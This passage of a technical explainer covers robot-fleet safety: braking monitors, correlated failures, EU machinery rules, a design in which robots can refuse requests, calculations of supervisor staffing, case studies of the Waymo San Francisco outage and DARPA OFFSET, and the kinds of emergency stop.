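If the monitor checks every 0.05 seconds, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 0.1 metres between checks. With a pallet 2.25 metres ahead, the monitor can let the command run, because 2.15 metres will remain at the next check and the robot needs 2.1 metres to stop. At that check, waiting again would leave only 2.05 metres, so the backup applies the brakes and the robot stops 5 centimetres short of the pallet. A real design would add a margin for worn brakes, heavy loads and measurement errors.

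The same monitor can enforce a speed cap, a minimum separation and rules for particular zones. The cap is the easiest because it needs only the wheel speed. Separation needs a scanner, and the correct distance depends on the speed. At a blind corner where the scanner reaches only 1 metre past the end of a rack, the formula shows that a robot can avoid a stationary obstacle only below about 1.4 metres per second. Zone limits are harder because the robot has to know where it is. If the safety layer takes its position from the coordinator, an error in the shared position data can switch off the limit that should contain that error. A floor marker that the robot's safety controller reads directly avoids this dependence.

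The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the world. The oil in aisle 14 is too thin for the scanner to detect, but it might halve the braking rate. The robot would then need 4.1 metres to stop, but its monitor would still use 2.1 metres in its calculations. The coordinator's camera provides better information than the safety layer has, so the robot should accept an order to slow down. At 1.4 metres per second, it could stop within 2.1 metres even on the oil. If the camera misses the spill, the robot loses this extra protection but keeps its usual speed cap.

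For some machines, cutting the power creates a hazard. A walking humanoid that loses power to its legs falls over, so its backup controller has to keep it balanced until it reaches a stable position. That makes the backup more complicated and harder to verify, which weakens the main argument for the method.

### Hazards between robots that work as designed

A monitor on each robot isn't enough to make the group safe. Suppose an engineer wants to fit more robots into the main aisle. The safety layers treat any object ahead as stationary, so a robot at full speed has to stay at least 2.1 metres behind the next one. The engineer reasons that a moving robot in front also needs room to stop, and lets moving robots follow one another at 1 metre.

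An empty robot in front now detects a picker, brakes at 4 metres per second squared and stops in half a metre. The robot behind is carrying a full shelf and can only brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2.1 metres to stop after the first one starts braking. It has 1.5 metres, which is the 1-metre gap plus the half metre the front robot travels. It hits the front robot at about 1.1 metres per second, possibly pushing it into the picker. Both robots detected the obstacle in front of them, reacted on time and braked as their makers had specified. The mistake was in the 1-metre rule, which was set as if all robots brake alike. This pair needed a gap of at least 1.6 metres.

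The public evidence about a 2021 warehouse fire is not enough to establish it as a real example here. On 16 July 2021, fire broke out at the British online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, where robots travel over a large storage grid. Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021) reported the next day that around 800 staff had left before the fire brigade arrived. It repeated reports that two robots had collided, but the London Fire Brigade still considered the cause unclear. Ten days after the fire, Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributed it to a collision of three robots.

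The company confirmed the collision but didn't explain why the robots met or how the impact started a fire. One robot may have had a faulty wheel, or the central software may have sent two of them into the same space. Erith would be an example of properly working robots creating a hazard together only if the software caused the collision.

The fire is better evidence about consequences. According to The Independent's *Major fire breaks out at Ocado warehouse after three robots collide*, around 100 firefighters and 15 fire engines attended, and the blaze was under control at 2.17 the next morning. Nobody was hurt and the fire damaged less than 1 percent of the grid, but Ocado lost an estimated £35m in revenue (InternetRetailing, *Erith fulfilment centre fire costs Ocado an estimated £35m in lost revenue*, 2021). An assessor who considered only what one robot could do to another would have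 expected much less damage.

### One cause in many robots

A correlated failure is a fault or difficulty that affects many robots at once because of a shared cause. Maps, models and credentials are common sources of such failures in a fleet.

Suppose an engineer uploads a new map and accidentally leaves out a walkway. All 200 robots then treat the walkway as ordinary floor. If the safety layer reads its zones from the same file, that one omission removes both of the walkway's safeguards, the route restriction and the lower speed cap.

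Multiplying the failure rates of the coordinator and the safety layer can understate the risk. If each misses a person once in a thousand encounters, and their failures are independent, both miss the person once in a million encounters. But if both rely on the same image model, and it fails to recognise someone who is kneeling, both may miss that person every time. An auditor who reads "one in a million" in a risk assessment should ask what the two safeguards have in common.

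The operator can keep a separate copy of the safety zones that the coordinator can read but not edit, and can use a different kind of sensor for the safety layer than for the shared picture. The operator can also install updates on ten robots first and wait a day before updating the rest. This won't reveal every problem, particularly one that appears only on a crowded floor, but it limits how many robots can fail in the meantime.

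Credentials are digital keys that machines use to prove their identity. If all the robots accept one shared key, anyone who obtains it may be able to command the whole fleet. Each robot should have its own key, so that the operator can withdraw one robot's key without disconnecting the others.

To protect the command channel, the robot has to verify that each command comes from an authorised sender, that nobody altered it on the way, and that it isn't an old message sent again. It should also check whether the sender is allowed to give that kind of command. A maintenance tablet, for example, might be allowed to read a robot's battery level but not to move the robot. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the messages, and a log of failed attempts helps the operator notice attempted break-ins.

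None of this helps when the coordinator is faulty or an intruder controls it, because its commands still carry valid credentials. The robot's own limits therefore have to apply to authentic commands too.

### What the safety rules require

On 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive as the European Union's main law on machine safety. The details here follow the consolidated text of 29 May 2026, which has no legal force of its own. Member states may not obstruct the sale of products that suppliers placed on the market under the directive before the changeover, so fleets will contain machines from both regimes for years. The regulation excludes road vehicles such as robotaxis, military machines, and aircraft to the extent that aviation law covers their risks.

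For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation comes close to requiring the safety layer described above. The machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when it receives orders through a remote supervisory function. The machine must also work inside an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed. A robot-only floor could rely on its fence, but the example warehouse needs detection devices because pickers walk among the robots.

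A failed wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. Under VDA 5050, a disconnected robot continues to its last released point. This seems compatible with that requirement, provided the robot's own protection keeps working along the way.

The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase. Machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" also may not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". If a delivery robot's defined task covers only carrying shelves, a new task invented by an active coordinator, such as photographing a spill, may fall outside that definition.

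An independent assessment body has to examine safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. A supplier of a conventional braking monitor can often avoid that step, which is another practical reason to keep the monitor simple.

#### The supervisor's limited powers

The European Union defines a supervisory function as a way to watch an autonomous machine remotely, though not permanently, and give it limited orders. The supervisor may stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The function may allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. It must also alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that require intervention. The machine must be unable to operate when the function is inactive.

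These rules suit one large machine with one person watching it. The supervisor's information must give a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, but the provision sets no maximum number of machines per person. Four people supervising 200 robots might comply if their screens and alerts were good enough, but a regulator might disagree.

It is also unclear where the coordinator fits. It sends routes all day, which goes beyond the three permitted actions, so it can't simply be the supervisory function. More plausibly, the coordinator is part of the machine. The regulation's definition of machinery includes several machines arranged and controlled to "function as an integral whole", and the risk assessment must then cover the interactions between them. If a fleet meets that definition, assessing each robot alone is not enough, and somebody has to examine cases such as the 1-metre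 rule. The regulation doesn't mention robot fleets by name, so operators will need guidance from regulators.

#### What the machine must record

The regulation requires all control systems to have a log that traces interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on the market or into service. This log must run for five years after each upload. Self-evolving machinery must also record data about how its software-based safety systems make safety-related decisions, and keep each piece of data for one year.

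Both logs exist to show an authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies. They cover less than an investigator of a fleet incident would want. If the robot's safety controller brakes for a picker, the one-year duty may cover that decision. It probably doesn't cover the coordinator's earlier decision to send thirty robots past that picker, unless the coordinator was performing a safety function.

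The European Union also requires safety-critical software and data to be protected against accidental or intentional corruption. Connecting another device, even remotely, must not create a hazard, and where the risks warrant it, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks. The machine must be able to identify its installed safety software at any time and must collect evidence of changes to it. The separate EU AI Act may add further duties.

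#### The technical standards

The regulation states what a machine must achieve, and technical standards describe ways of achieving it. Which standard matters most depends on the robot.

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks and their systems, including how to prepare the areas where they drive. It is the natural starting point for robots that carry shelves or pallets. In the United States, the R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots. The first part covers the robot itself, and the second covers integrating robots into a system and a site, which is where decisions about routes and shared space belong.

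ISO 10218:2025 is mainly about industrial robot arms, so it becomes relevant when a mobile base carries one. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) says the first part treats the robot as an "incomplete machine" and excludes service robots in places open to the public. The second part covers integrating robot applications and cells, with an emphasis on risk assessment, according to The Robot Report. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists clearer requirements for functional safety (how reliably protective functions must work) among the main changes, along with cybersecurity where it affects robot safety. The American version is R15.06-2025, and ANSI describes a third part on the use of robot cells.

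A manufacturer that follows a standard on the European Union's official list can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the machine-safety company IBF Solutions, both parts of ISO 10218:2025 joined that list on 7 September 2026, but under the old directive, which expires in January. The listing doesn't establish that the standard meets the new requirements, such as those for the supervisory function. A certificate for a robot arm would also provide little information about the software that directs 200 machines.

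### Leaving the final decision with each robot

A more radical way to limit a coordinator is to let each robot refuse instructions. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fleet in which each robot keeps its own rules and list of abilities, and is responsible for recovering from its own faults. A shared layer helps robots find one another and request help, but never carries out actions itself.

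Suppose robot A has to deliver a package behind a locked door that it can't open. It searches a shared registry, finds that robot B can open secure doors, and sends B a request. Robot B checks the request against its own rules and current state. It can accept, defer, negotiate or reject, and if it accepts, it decides how to open the door.

The design separates the right to ask from the right to execute. Robot B may have good reason to refuse a request that robot A has permission to make. The right to override B's schedule is also separate, and the designer can rule it out, restrict it to emergencies, or let a request gain priority or interrupt current work. Permission doesn't pass along a chain, so even if A may ask B and B may ask C, A can't give orders to C. A final setting determines which records the system must keep.

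The two robots' rules combine to give "allow", "deny" or "review", and "review" sends the case to a person. Faults are also handled in a fixed order. The robot first tries to recover alone, then asks another robot, then lets the shared layer reassign the task, and finally calls a human supervisor. In one demonstration, a heavy-transport robot with a failing gripper used up its two recovery attempts in 30 seconds before the fault went to the next step.

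Qin and colleagues compared their design with a central controller and with a system that splits each robot's software into four separate decision-makers. They ran five scenarios twenty times with each design, using four simulated robots:

| Measure | Federated | Central | Four decision-makers per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 93% | 94% | 84% |
| Decisions with one clearly responsible robot or supervisor in the log | 94% | 69% | 53% |
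| Failures resolved by the robot itself or another robot | 89% | 51% | 80% |
| Conflicts over authority, per run | 1.04 | 3.79 | 8.11 |
| Actions despite a failed rule check, per run | 0.40 | 1.66 | 3.34 |
| Time to reassign a task or escalate a fault | 3.01 s | 2.07 s | 5.18 s |
| Runs that needed the fleet supervisor | 14% | 32% | 19% |

The federated design completed about as many tasks as the central controller and needed a supervisor in fewer than half as many runs. With 16 robots, it completed 88 percent of tasks, compared with 81 percent for the central controller.

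The comparison is weaker than these numbers suggest because the researchers built both competitors, which they call the most important limitation of their evaluation. Their central controller gave robots no ability to recover locally, so its low rate of local recovery was a result of the design. When two tasks needed the same door-opening robot, the controller assigned both at once and caused a conflict in 85 percent of runs. A well-designed central coordinator would queue one of them.

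The measure of responsibility also favours the federated design. In one worked example, the central system scored only 3 out of 10 because its log recorded the coordinator as responsible for seven decisions, and the researchers treated the coordinator as a relay that hid the robots responsible. In a fleet where the coordinator chooses the action, recording it as responsible would be correct.

The simulation also left out physical movement, sensor errors and lost messages, so it tested whether the rules for requests and permissions work but provided no evidence about collisions. The access rules can't replace a braking monitor, and they don't secure the network. For network security, the paper suggests adding a layer such as SROS2, a set of security tools for the robot software ROS 2.

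Qin and colleagues report that reassigning a task or escalating a fault took almost a second longer than under central control. They expect the extra checks to work poorly in emergencies in which one person has to redirect every robot at once. Two robots carrying opposite ends of a heavy object are another difficult case, because they have to adjust their grips within milliseconds and can't exchange a formal request each time. Withdrawing a robot's permission takes effect only at its next request, so a human supervisor would need a separate way to stop an action already in progress.

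The design also leaves shared dependencies in place. When the researchers removed the registry, average task completion in that set of runs fell from 95 to 46 percent, and success in the locked-door scenario fell from 95 to 20 percent. The robots could still operate alone, but they could no longer look up one another's abilities.

The example warehouse could give its robots the right to refuse and still plan centrally. The coordinator would work out joint routes for all 200 robots, and each robot would check its part against limits that the coordinator can't edit. One robot's refusal would still affect others. In the narrow aisle, B has to wait so that A and C can go first. If A refuses to enter because its brakes are worn, B waits unnecessarily, and C may be stuck behind A. A robot that refuses therefore has to send its refusal and the reason immediately, so that the coordinator can change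 the other routes too.

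## Working out how many supervisors a fleet needs

When a robot refuses a command or a coordinator requests approval to reopen an aisle, a person has to respond. In the example warehouse, four supervisors receive such requests from 200 robots, or 50 robots each. Whether four supervisors are enough depends on how often requests arrive, how long each takes to answer and how many arrive at the same time.

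### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots one supervisor can handle at a given level of performance. The usual formula, from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, uses neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again.

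Suppose a warehouse robot works unattended for 3,570 seconds and then needs a 30-second answer, so that it asks once an hour. It uses 30 of every 3,600 seconds of a supervisor's time, or 1/120. Olsen and Goodrich call this fraction the robot's attention demand, and fan-out is one divided by it:

attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

fan-out = 1 ÷ attention demand = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

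Here, 3,570 divided by 30 is 119, and adding one gives a fan-out of 120. The supervisor has time to help one robot (the "plus one") and then 119 others before the first needs help again.

The original formula uses "interaction effort" instead of interaction time because much of the work is mental, and an observer with a stopwatch can't tell whether a supervisor is thinking about a robot or daydreaming. Olsen and Goodrich divide this effort into choosing a robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into commands. They think understanding the situation probably limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. For example, a supervisor who has just dealt with a jammed lift has to work out where robot 62 is, what it is carrying and why it stopped.

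Neglect time is also hard to measure. An operator could increase it by halving the robots' speed, since slower robots reach their next problem later, but the robots would also deliver fewer goods. A supervisor who doesn't trust a robot will check on it before it needs help. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* therefore uses activity time, how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long a person thinks it can.

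### Waiting, and problems nobody notices

The basic formula leaves out any delay between a robot needing help and a supervisor starting to help it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A robot may wait because the supervisor is busy with another robot or hasn't noticed that it needs help. In both cases the robot is performing below the acceptable level, so Cummings and Mitchell add the wait to the interaction time. If the warehouse robots wait an average of 30 seconds, fan-out drops from 120 to about 60.

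Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated military drones. Unexpected events forced the operators to change the planned missions seven times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other. Each group of three had a different version of the software. The simplest showed a table of times, while the most automated armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

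Drones waited an average of 264 seconds for help when the operator had not noticed they needed it, compared with 35 seconds when they were in a queue. When Cummings and Mitchell included the delays from the harder session in the formula, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. The smallest drop, 36 percent, was for the most automated version, so even operators with little routine work missed problems.

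Another version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and long queues formed late in the session. Only three people used each version, so this is weak evidence about the design. Still, a warehouse operator should be wary of giving supervisors tools that could draw them into fine-tuning traffic while robots wait for help.

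The findings also mean that counting requests for help underestimates how much attention a fleet needs. A robot that drives through an undetected oil spill doesn't send a request, so someone needs time to look for such robots.

The revised formula is difficult to use for planning because waiting time depends on the number of robots per supervisor, which is the number the planner is trying to find. A wait measured with 20 robots doesn't show how long the wait would be with 50. Cummings and Mitchell intend the result only as an upper limit. Olsen and Goodrich describe a more direct test, which adds robots to a supervisor's team until another no longer improves the overall result. This takes many trials, but it measures the whole team at work and doesn't require measuring how long a supervisor spends thinking.

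### Four supervisors for 200 robots

If each of the 200 robots asks once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the requests create 6,000 seconds of work an hour. Four supervisors have 14,400 seconds between them, so they are busy 42 percent of the time. If the requests arrive independently, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of a little over one second.

But 30 seconds may only be enough to read an alert and press a button. If understanding the scene takes another minute, each request takes 90 seconds and the load rises to 125 percent. One supervisor's fan-out is then 40, so four supervisors can handle 160 robots.

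The queue levels off in this case at about 40 robots, each waiting around 15 minutes, because a robot that is already waiting sends no new requests. The supervisors' screens would show a steady queue and a steady flow of answers, even though a fifth of the fleet was standing still.

| Time per request | Work per hour | Load on four supervisors | Load on three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 6,000 s | 42% | 56% |
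| 50 s | 10,000 s | 69% | 93% |
| 90 s | 18,000 s | 125% | 167% |

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. By that standard, four supervisors can spend about 50 seconds on each request, but only if nobody takes a break. When one does, the same requests keep the other three busy 93 percent of the time.

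A break also increases the number of robots that each remaining supervisor watches, from 50 to about 67. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) studied sudden changes of this kind in simulation. Its 34 participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and the participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

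Changes of two drones from one clip to the next had little effect on accuracy. Participants did worse when the number rose by eight or twelve than when it stayed the same, and many described large jumps as surprising or disorienting. Their reported workload stayed higher after small decreases than after no change. These results are a reason to hand over robots in small batches before a break, though spotting a missing drone is very different from answering a robot's question. Hunt and colleagues also consider it impractical to define one manageable swarm size for every task.

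### When every robot asks at once

Now suppose a software update makes the robots less reliable at interpreting the yellow lines on the warehouse floor. Within five minutes, all 200 stop at a line and request permission to cross. At 30 seconds per request, the four supervisors can handle eight a minute, or 40 in the five minutes. The other 160 robots are still waiting, and the last one waits 20 more minutes.

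If no more requests arrive that hour, the supervisors will have answered 200 in 6,000 seconds of work. Their average load is 42 percent, the same as in the hour when almost no requests had to wait. A report that gives only hourly averages would show no difference between the two hours.

Fan-out has the same weakness. The formula uses each robot's average neglect time, which doesn't show whether robots need help at the same time. They often do, because the shared causes that make robots fail together also make them need help together. An active coordinator can make this worse by sending 30 robots down the same aisle, where they all meet the same obstacle.

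More supervisors would shorten the wait, but most of them would have little to do for the rest of the hour:

| Supervisors | Average load that hour | Wait of the last robot |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42% | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 21% | 7.5 minutes |
| 10 | 17% | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 8% | Under 1 minute |

Few companies would pay 20 people to be busy 8 percent of the time, so the operator has to decide how long a robot may wait during the worst rush it considers plausible. It can then hire enough people to meet that limit or find ways to reduce the rush. The 70 percent guideline is still useful for ordinary hours, but it can't replace this second calculation.

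### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the street. Fortune describes videos of cars that failed to cross intersections and others that stopped in the middle, forcing drivers to swerve around them. One resident found five Waymo cars crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

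Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that their choice is the safest. (Remote assistants advise a car or answer its questions from a distance, without steering it.) The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog. Some answers arrived late, and the delays added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed.

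Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they had worked during smaller outages. On Saturday evening the company paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

Waymo's post doesn't give the number of requests, the time per answer or the number of assistants on duty. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, the work would have taken about 58 hours, which 12 people could do in five hours if the requests arrived evenly. The backlog therefore suggests that requests arrived in bunches, that answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or that few assistants were available. The 7,000 figure includes only successful crossings, so it doesn't show how many cars got stuck or asked repeatedly.

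Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety and professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems, and warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

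Waymo emphasised the extraordinary size of the outage, while Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable" in a post quoted by Smart Cities Dive. The outage may well have been unusually large, but Waymo had designed its cars to request confirmation at some dark signals, so it could have predicted that a large outage would produce many requests. Management is also hard to separate from software here, because the cars' rules generated the requests that the assistants had to answer.

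Before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith offered several hypotheses, which he labelled as speculation. In Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the possibilities are:

- The power cut may have disabled wireless communications, leaving the cars unable to receive help.
- The assistants may have been able to reach the cars, but the cars may have rejected every recommendation.
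- Waymo may have lacked a good system for sorting, queuing and reassigning requests when there were too many. Smith says a poor system can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone.

The backlog Waymo later described fits the third hypothesis, but a well-run queue with too few assistants could also have produced it. So could communication problems, because slow connections would have made each answer take longer.

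Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who helps the second car in a line achieves nothing until the first one moves. He suggests that such jams may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent, because the cars need help in a particular order.

Waymo said it would give its cars more information about regional outages so they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders. On 5 January 2026, Smart Cities Dive reported that the company was rolling out the software update across the fleet.

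The update reduces the demand for assistants instead of adding more. This makes sense if the assistants almost always confirmed what the car was about to do, but it removes a useful safeguard if they often corrected the car. Waymo doesn't say how often an assistant's answer changed a car's decision, so outsiders can't judge which is closer to the truth.

### What 70 assistants for 3,000 cars can show

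According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), as of 17 February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, which looks similar to the warehouse's one supervisor for every 50 robots.

The two ratios aren't comparable, though. Waymo's assistants answer specific requests rather than continuously monitoring the cars, and a car may reject their advice. The 3,000 cars are the whole fleet, which may be larger than the number on the road at one time. The 70 assistants include a specialised team for more complex tasks, such as coordinating with emergency responders and managing what happens after a collision.

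Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. The cars give more than 400,000 rides a week, so assistants can spend an average of at most 106 seconds on each ride. That may be plenty if most rides need no help.

But this average again doesn't show what happens at the busiest moments. Waymo doesn't say how many requests the assistants receive, how long they take to answer or how many of them can serve the same city during an emergency. The staffing figure also dates from two months after the power cut, so it can't show how many people were available that Saturday. A regulator would learn more from the longest wait for an answer during the busiest five minutes of the year.

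### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The best-documented field test of one person supervising a large group of robots comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) uses data collected during the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base. Small drones and ground robots searched the town for printed tags that stood for people, explosives and other objects.

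The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander could select a building and the task of surveying it, and the software could choose suitable vehicles. Each vehicle then planned its own path. The commander could also load a mission plan that launched dozens of vehicles within a minute or so.

Adams and colleagues collected workload data during 12 shifts, with two commanders taking turns. Both had helped develop the system and normally used its interface for several hours a week. In four shifts, rain forced the team to use only simulated vehicles. The other eight had between 27 and 140 physical vehicles available, often with simulated ones added. Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

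The average score was about 47. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 percent) showed overload, which adds up to about half an hour across all the shifts. The paper gives 3.2 percent, apparently because it divides by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.

The overload was concentrated in particular periods. On the day important visitors came to watch, the commander tried to get as many vehicles moving as possible. In the first 35 minutes, 16 percent of the estimates showed overload, compared with 5 percent during the rest of the shift. Many vehicles blocked one another after the launch, and the commander gave extra commands to free them instead of waiting for them to clear the blockage on their own.

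The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, the next day before the main launch. The network kept failing, and the commander was trying to send commands while the team restarted the system. A few minutes of broken communications could therefore be more demanding than supervising dozens of working vehicles. One commander also recalled "flying blind" when the positions on the display were at least half a minute old.

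The same commander felt overloaded when having to choose vehicles individually. During some shifts, the software could assign a physical drone when the team wanted a simulated one, which might endanger people in the launch area. The commander then had to check each vehicle before using it. Both commanders said that conversations with teammates added to their workload.

The study supports its title's claim only in a limited sense. One person commanded the vehicles, but others watched for hazards, changed batteries and ran the central software. Someone also had to walk through the launch area to reactivate drones that the exercise had put out of action. A company that counted only the commander would seriously underestimate the staff it needed.

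The workload measurements are also uncertain. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues took the visual workload value from a model of a different task, although the commander's job depended heavily on vision. The noise meter malfunctioned during every shift. The physical workload estimates relied partly on heart rate, so stress probably made them too high. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33, well below the algorithm's estimates. The study's two users were both experts, so it can't show how an ordinary employee would cope.

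Both commanders shared the work during the shift with 140 physical vehicles, so that shift doesn't show how many vehicles one supervisor can handle. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another system at the same exercise. Its developers wanted to find out whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. Both numbers are meaningful only alongside how much the vehicles could do on their own. Supervising a warehouse robot that needs a personal answer every hour is a different job from supervising a drone that accepts a group command and returns to base when its battery runs low.

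### Keeping the queue short

If the warehouse keeps its four supervisors, it can start preparing for another rush like the one at the yellow lines by using triage, which means answering the most urgent requests first. If 20 of the 160 waiting robots are blocking a pickers' walkway, the supervisors can clear them in two and a half minutes. If they answered requests in order of arrival, some of those 20 might wait almost 20 minutes.

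Triage does not shorten the whole queue, so the software also has to account for which robots are blocking others. When ten robots are lined up in an aisle, a supervisor should help the one at the front first, even if it sent its request last. The coordinator can identify that robot from the shared picture of the floor.

Automatic ranking can go wrong. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of software that ranks robots by lack of progress. It would keep showing the user a robot with a broken wheel, although the best decision may be to abandon it. Supervisors should therefore be able to take a robot off the list until a mechanic arrives. The screen should also show why a robot is at the top, because a supervisor who doesn't know will need longer to understand the situation.

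Answering robots in groups would save much more time. All 200 robots have the same question, so the supervisors could divide the floor into eight zones, check each zone on camera for 90 seconds and release all its robots with one command. With two zones each, they would finish in three minutes. OFFSET's commanders used a similar method to direct many vehicles at once. Adams told Oregon State University that a commander selects a "play" and makes minor adjustments, like a quarterback in American football. The usual fan-out formulas don't cover this method because they describe one person helping one robot at a time. Perkins (2025) also identifies this limitation in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*.

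One wrong answer to a group of requests can affect 25 robots. A robot may have stopped at a yellow line because a picker is kneeling there, and its request may look identical to the others. The supervisors should release one robot in each zone first and watch it cross. The software should also keep a request out of the group if the robot's sensors detect something unusual.

The warehouse can also reduce service before the queue fills. In the example, 40 requests arrive each minute and the supervisors answer eight, so the queue grows by 32 a minute. Suppose the coordinator has to stop sending robots toward the lines once the expected wait reaches two minutes. That happens when 16 robots are waiting, which takes 30 seconds. If the pause takes another minute to take effect, 60 robots will have asked for help and 12 will have received it. The supervisors can clear the remaining 48 in six minutes,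 while the other 140 robots wait where they don't block anyone. The coordinator can then restart them in small groups.

The trigger should depend on the expected wait, because a supervisor can be fully occupied for a minute without causing a problem. The coordinator should also be able to pause work without a manager's approval, just as it can close an aisle by itself. Waiting for approval would be especially unhelpful when the people who could give it were already overloaded.

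Robotaxis are harder to pause because they carry passengers and can block traffic wherever they stop. The operator can start by refusing new rides and keeping idle cars off the road while occupied cars finish their trips. It still needs a safe way to park the cars that can't continue, a problem that also came up during a robotaxi outage in Wuhan.

Smart Cities Dive reports that Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, and his coauthor argue that regulators should require robotaxi companies to take part in emergency simulations. The warehouse can run its own version during a quiet shift by sending its supervisors 200 practice requests in five minutes. If the last answer takes much longer than the company's chosen limit, the warehouse needs more supervisors, better grouping or an earlier pause.

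## Stopping a fleet safely

The pause that protects the supervisors' queue can take a minute to take effect. A picker who sees a robot heading for a colleague needs a stop within seconds, while an engineer replacing the coordinator's software wants every robot parked out of the way first. These stops use different paths and leave the robots in different states.

### Six kinds of stop

In the example warehouse, a robot moving at 2 metres per second takes two seconds to stop once it starts braking. The times in the table also include the delay before the brakes act, which is an illustrative 0.2 seconds for the emergency stop.

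| Stop | Who can trigger it | Path | Time until the robot stands still | What the other robots do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective stop of one robot | The robot's safety controller | From scanner to brakes, all on the robot | About 2 seconds | Keep working, though some may have to queue behind it |
| Emergency stop of a zone | Anyone who can reach a button | Safety wiring and a separate safety radio | 2.2 seconds | Keep working outside the zone, but may drive up to its edge |
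| Pause | A supervisor, the coordinator or a button on the robot | Ordinary network, except for the button | 2.3 seconds if the message arrives promptly | Keep working unless the pause includes them |
| Cancelled task | The coordinator, or a supervisor through it | Ordinary network | Like a pause, or longer if the robot has to reach a point on its route | Keep working, and one may take over the task |
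| Controlled withdrawal | A supervisor or the coordinator | Ordinary orders to drive to parking places | Minutes | Wait for their turn or make room |
| Shutdown of the coordinator | An engineer, or a crash | No stop command goes out | About 5 seconds with 8 metres released | Also stop at the end of their released stretches |

A robot may drive on by itself after a protective stop once its path is clear, but after an emergency stop a person has to decide that it is safe to continue. An emergency stop may cut the motors' power immediately or only after braking. A robot carrying a tall shelf usually needs to brake first, because an abrupt stop could tip the load.

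Shutting down the coordinator is a poor way to stop a fleet, because no program is left to move the robots out of one another's way. An engineer who trusts the coordinator should use it to park the robots before shutting it down. At one robot every three seconds, parking a fleet of 200 takes ten minutes. If the coordinator is sending dangerous commands, staff should trigger an emergency stop and then quickly cut the coordinator off, but they need another way to move the robots afterwards.

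### Pause and cancel in VDA 5050

VDA requires every robot to support three commands for these situations: start a pause, end a pause and cancel an order.

A paused robot stops driving without waiting to reach the next point, and it keeps its order. This works even inside a released stretch, where the coordinator can't change the route. In the oil-spill example, a pause could have halted the three robots already in aisle 14. But the robot's maker decides which actions can pause, so a robot might still finish lowering a shelf after its wheels have stopped.

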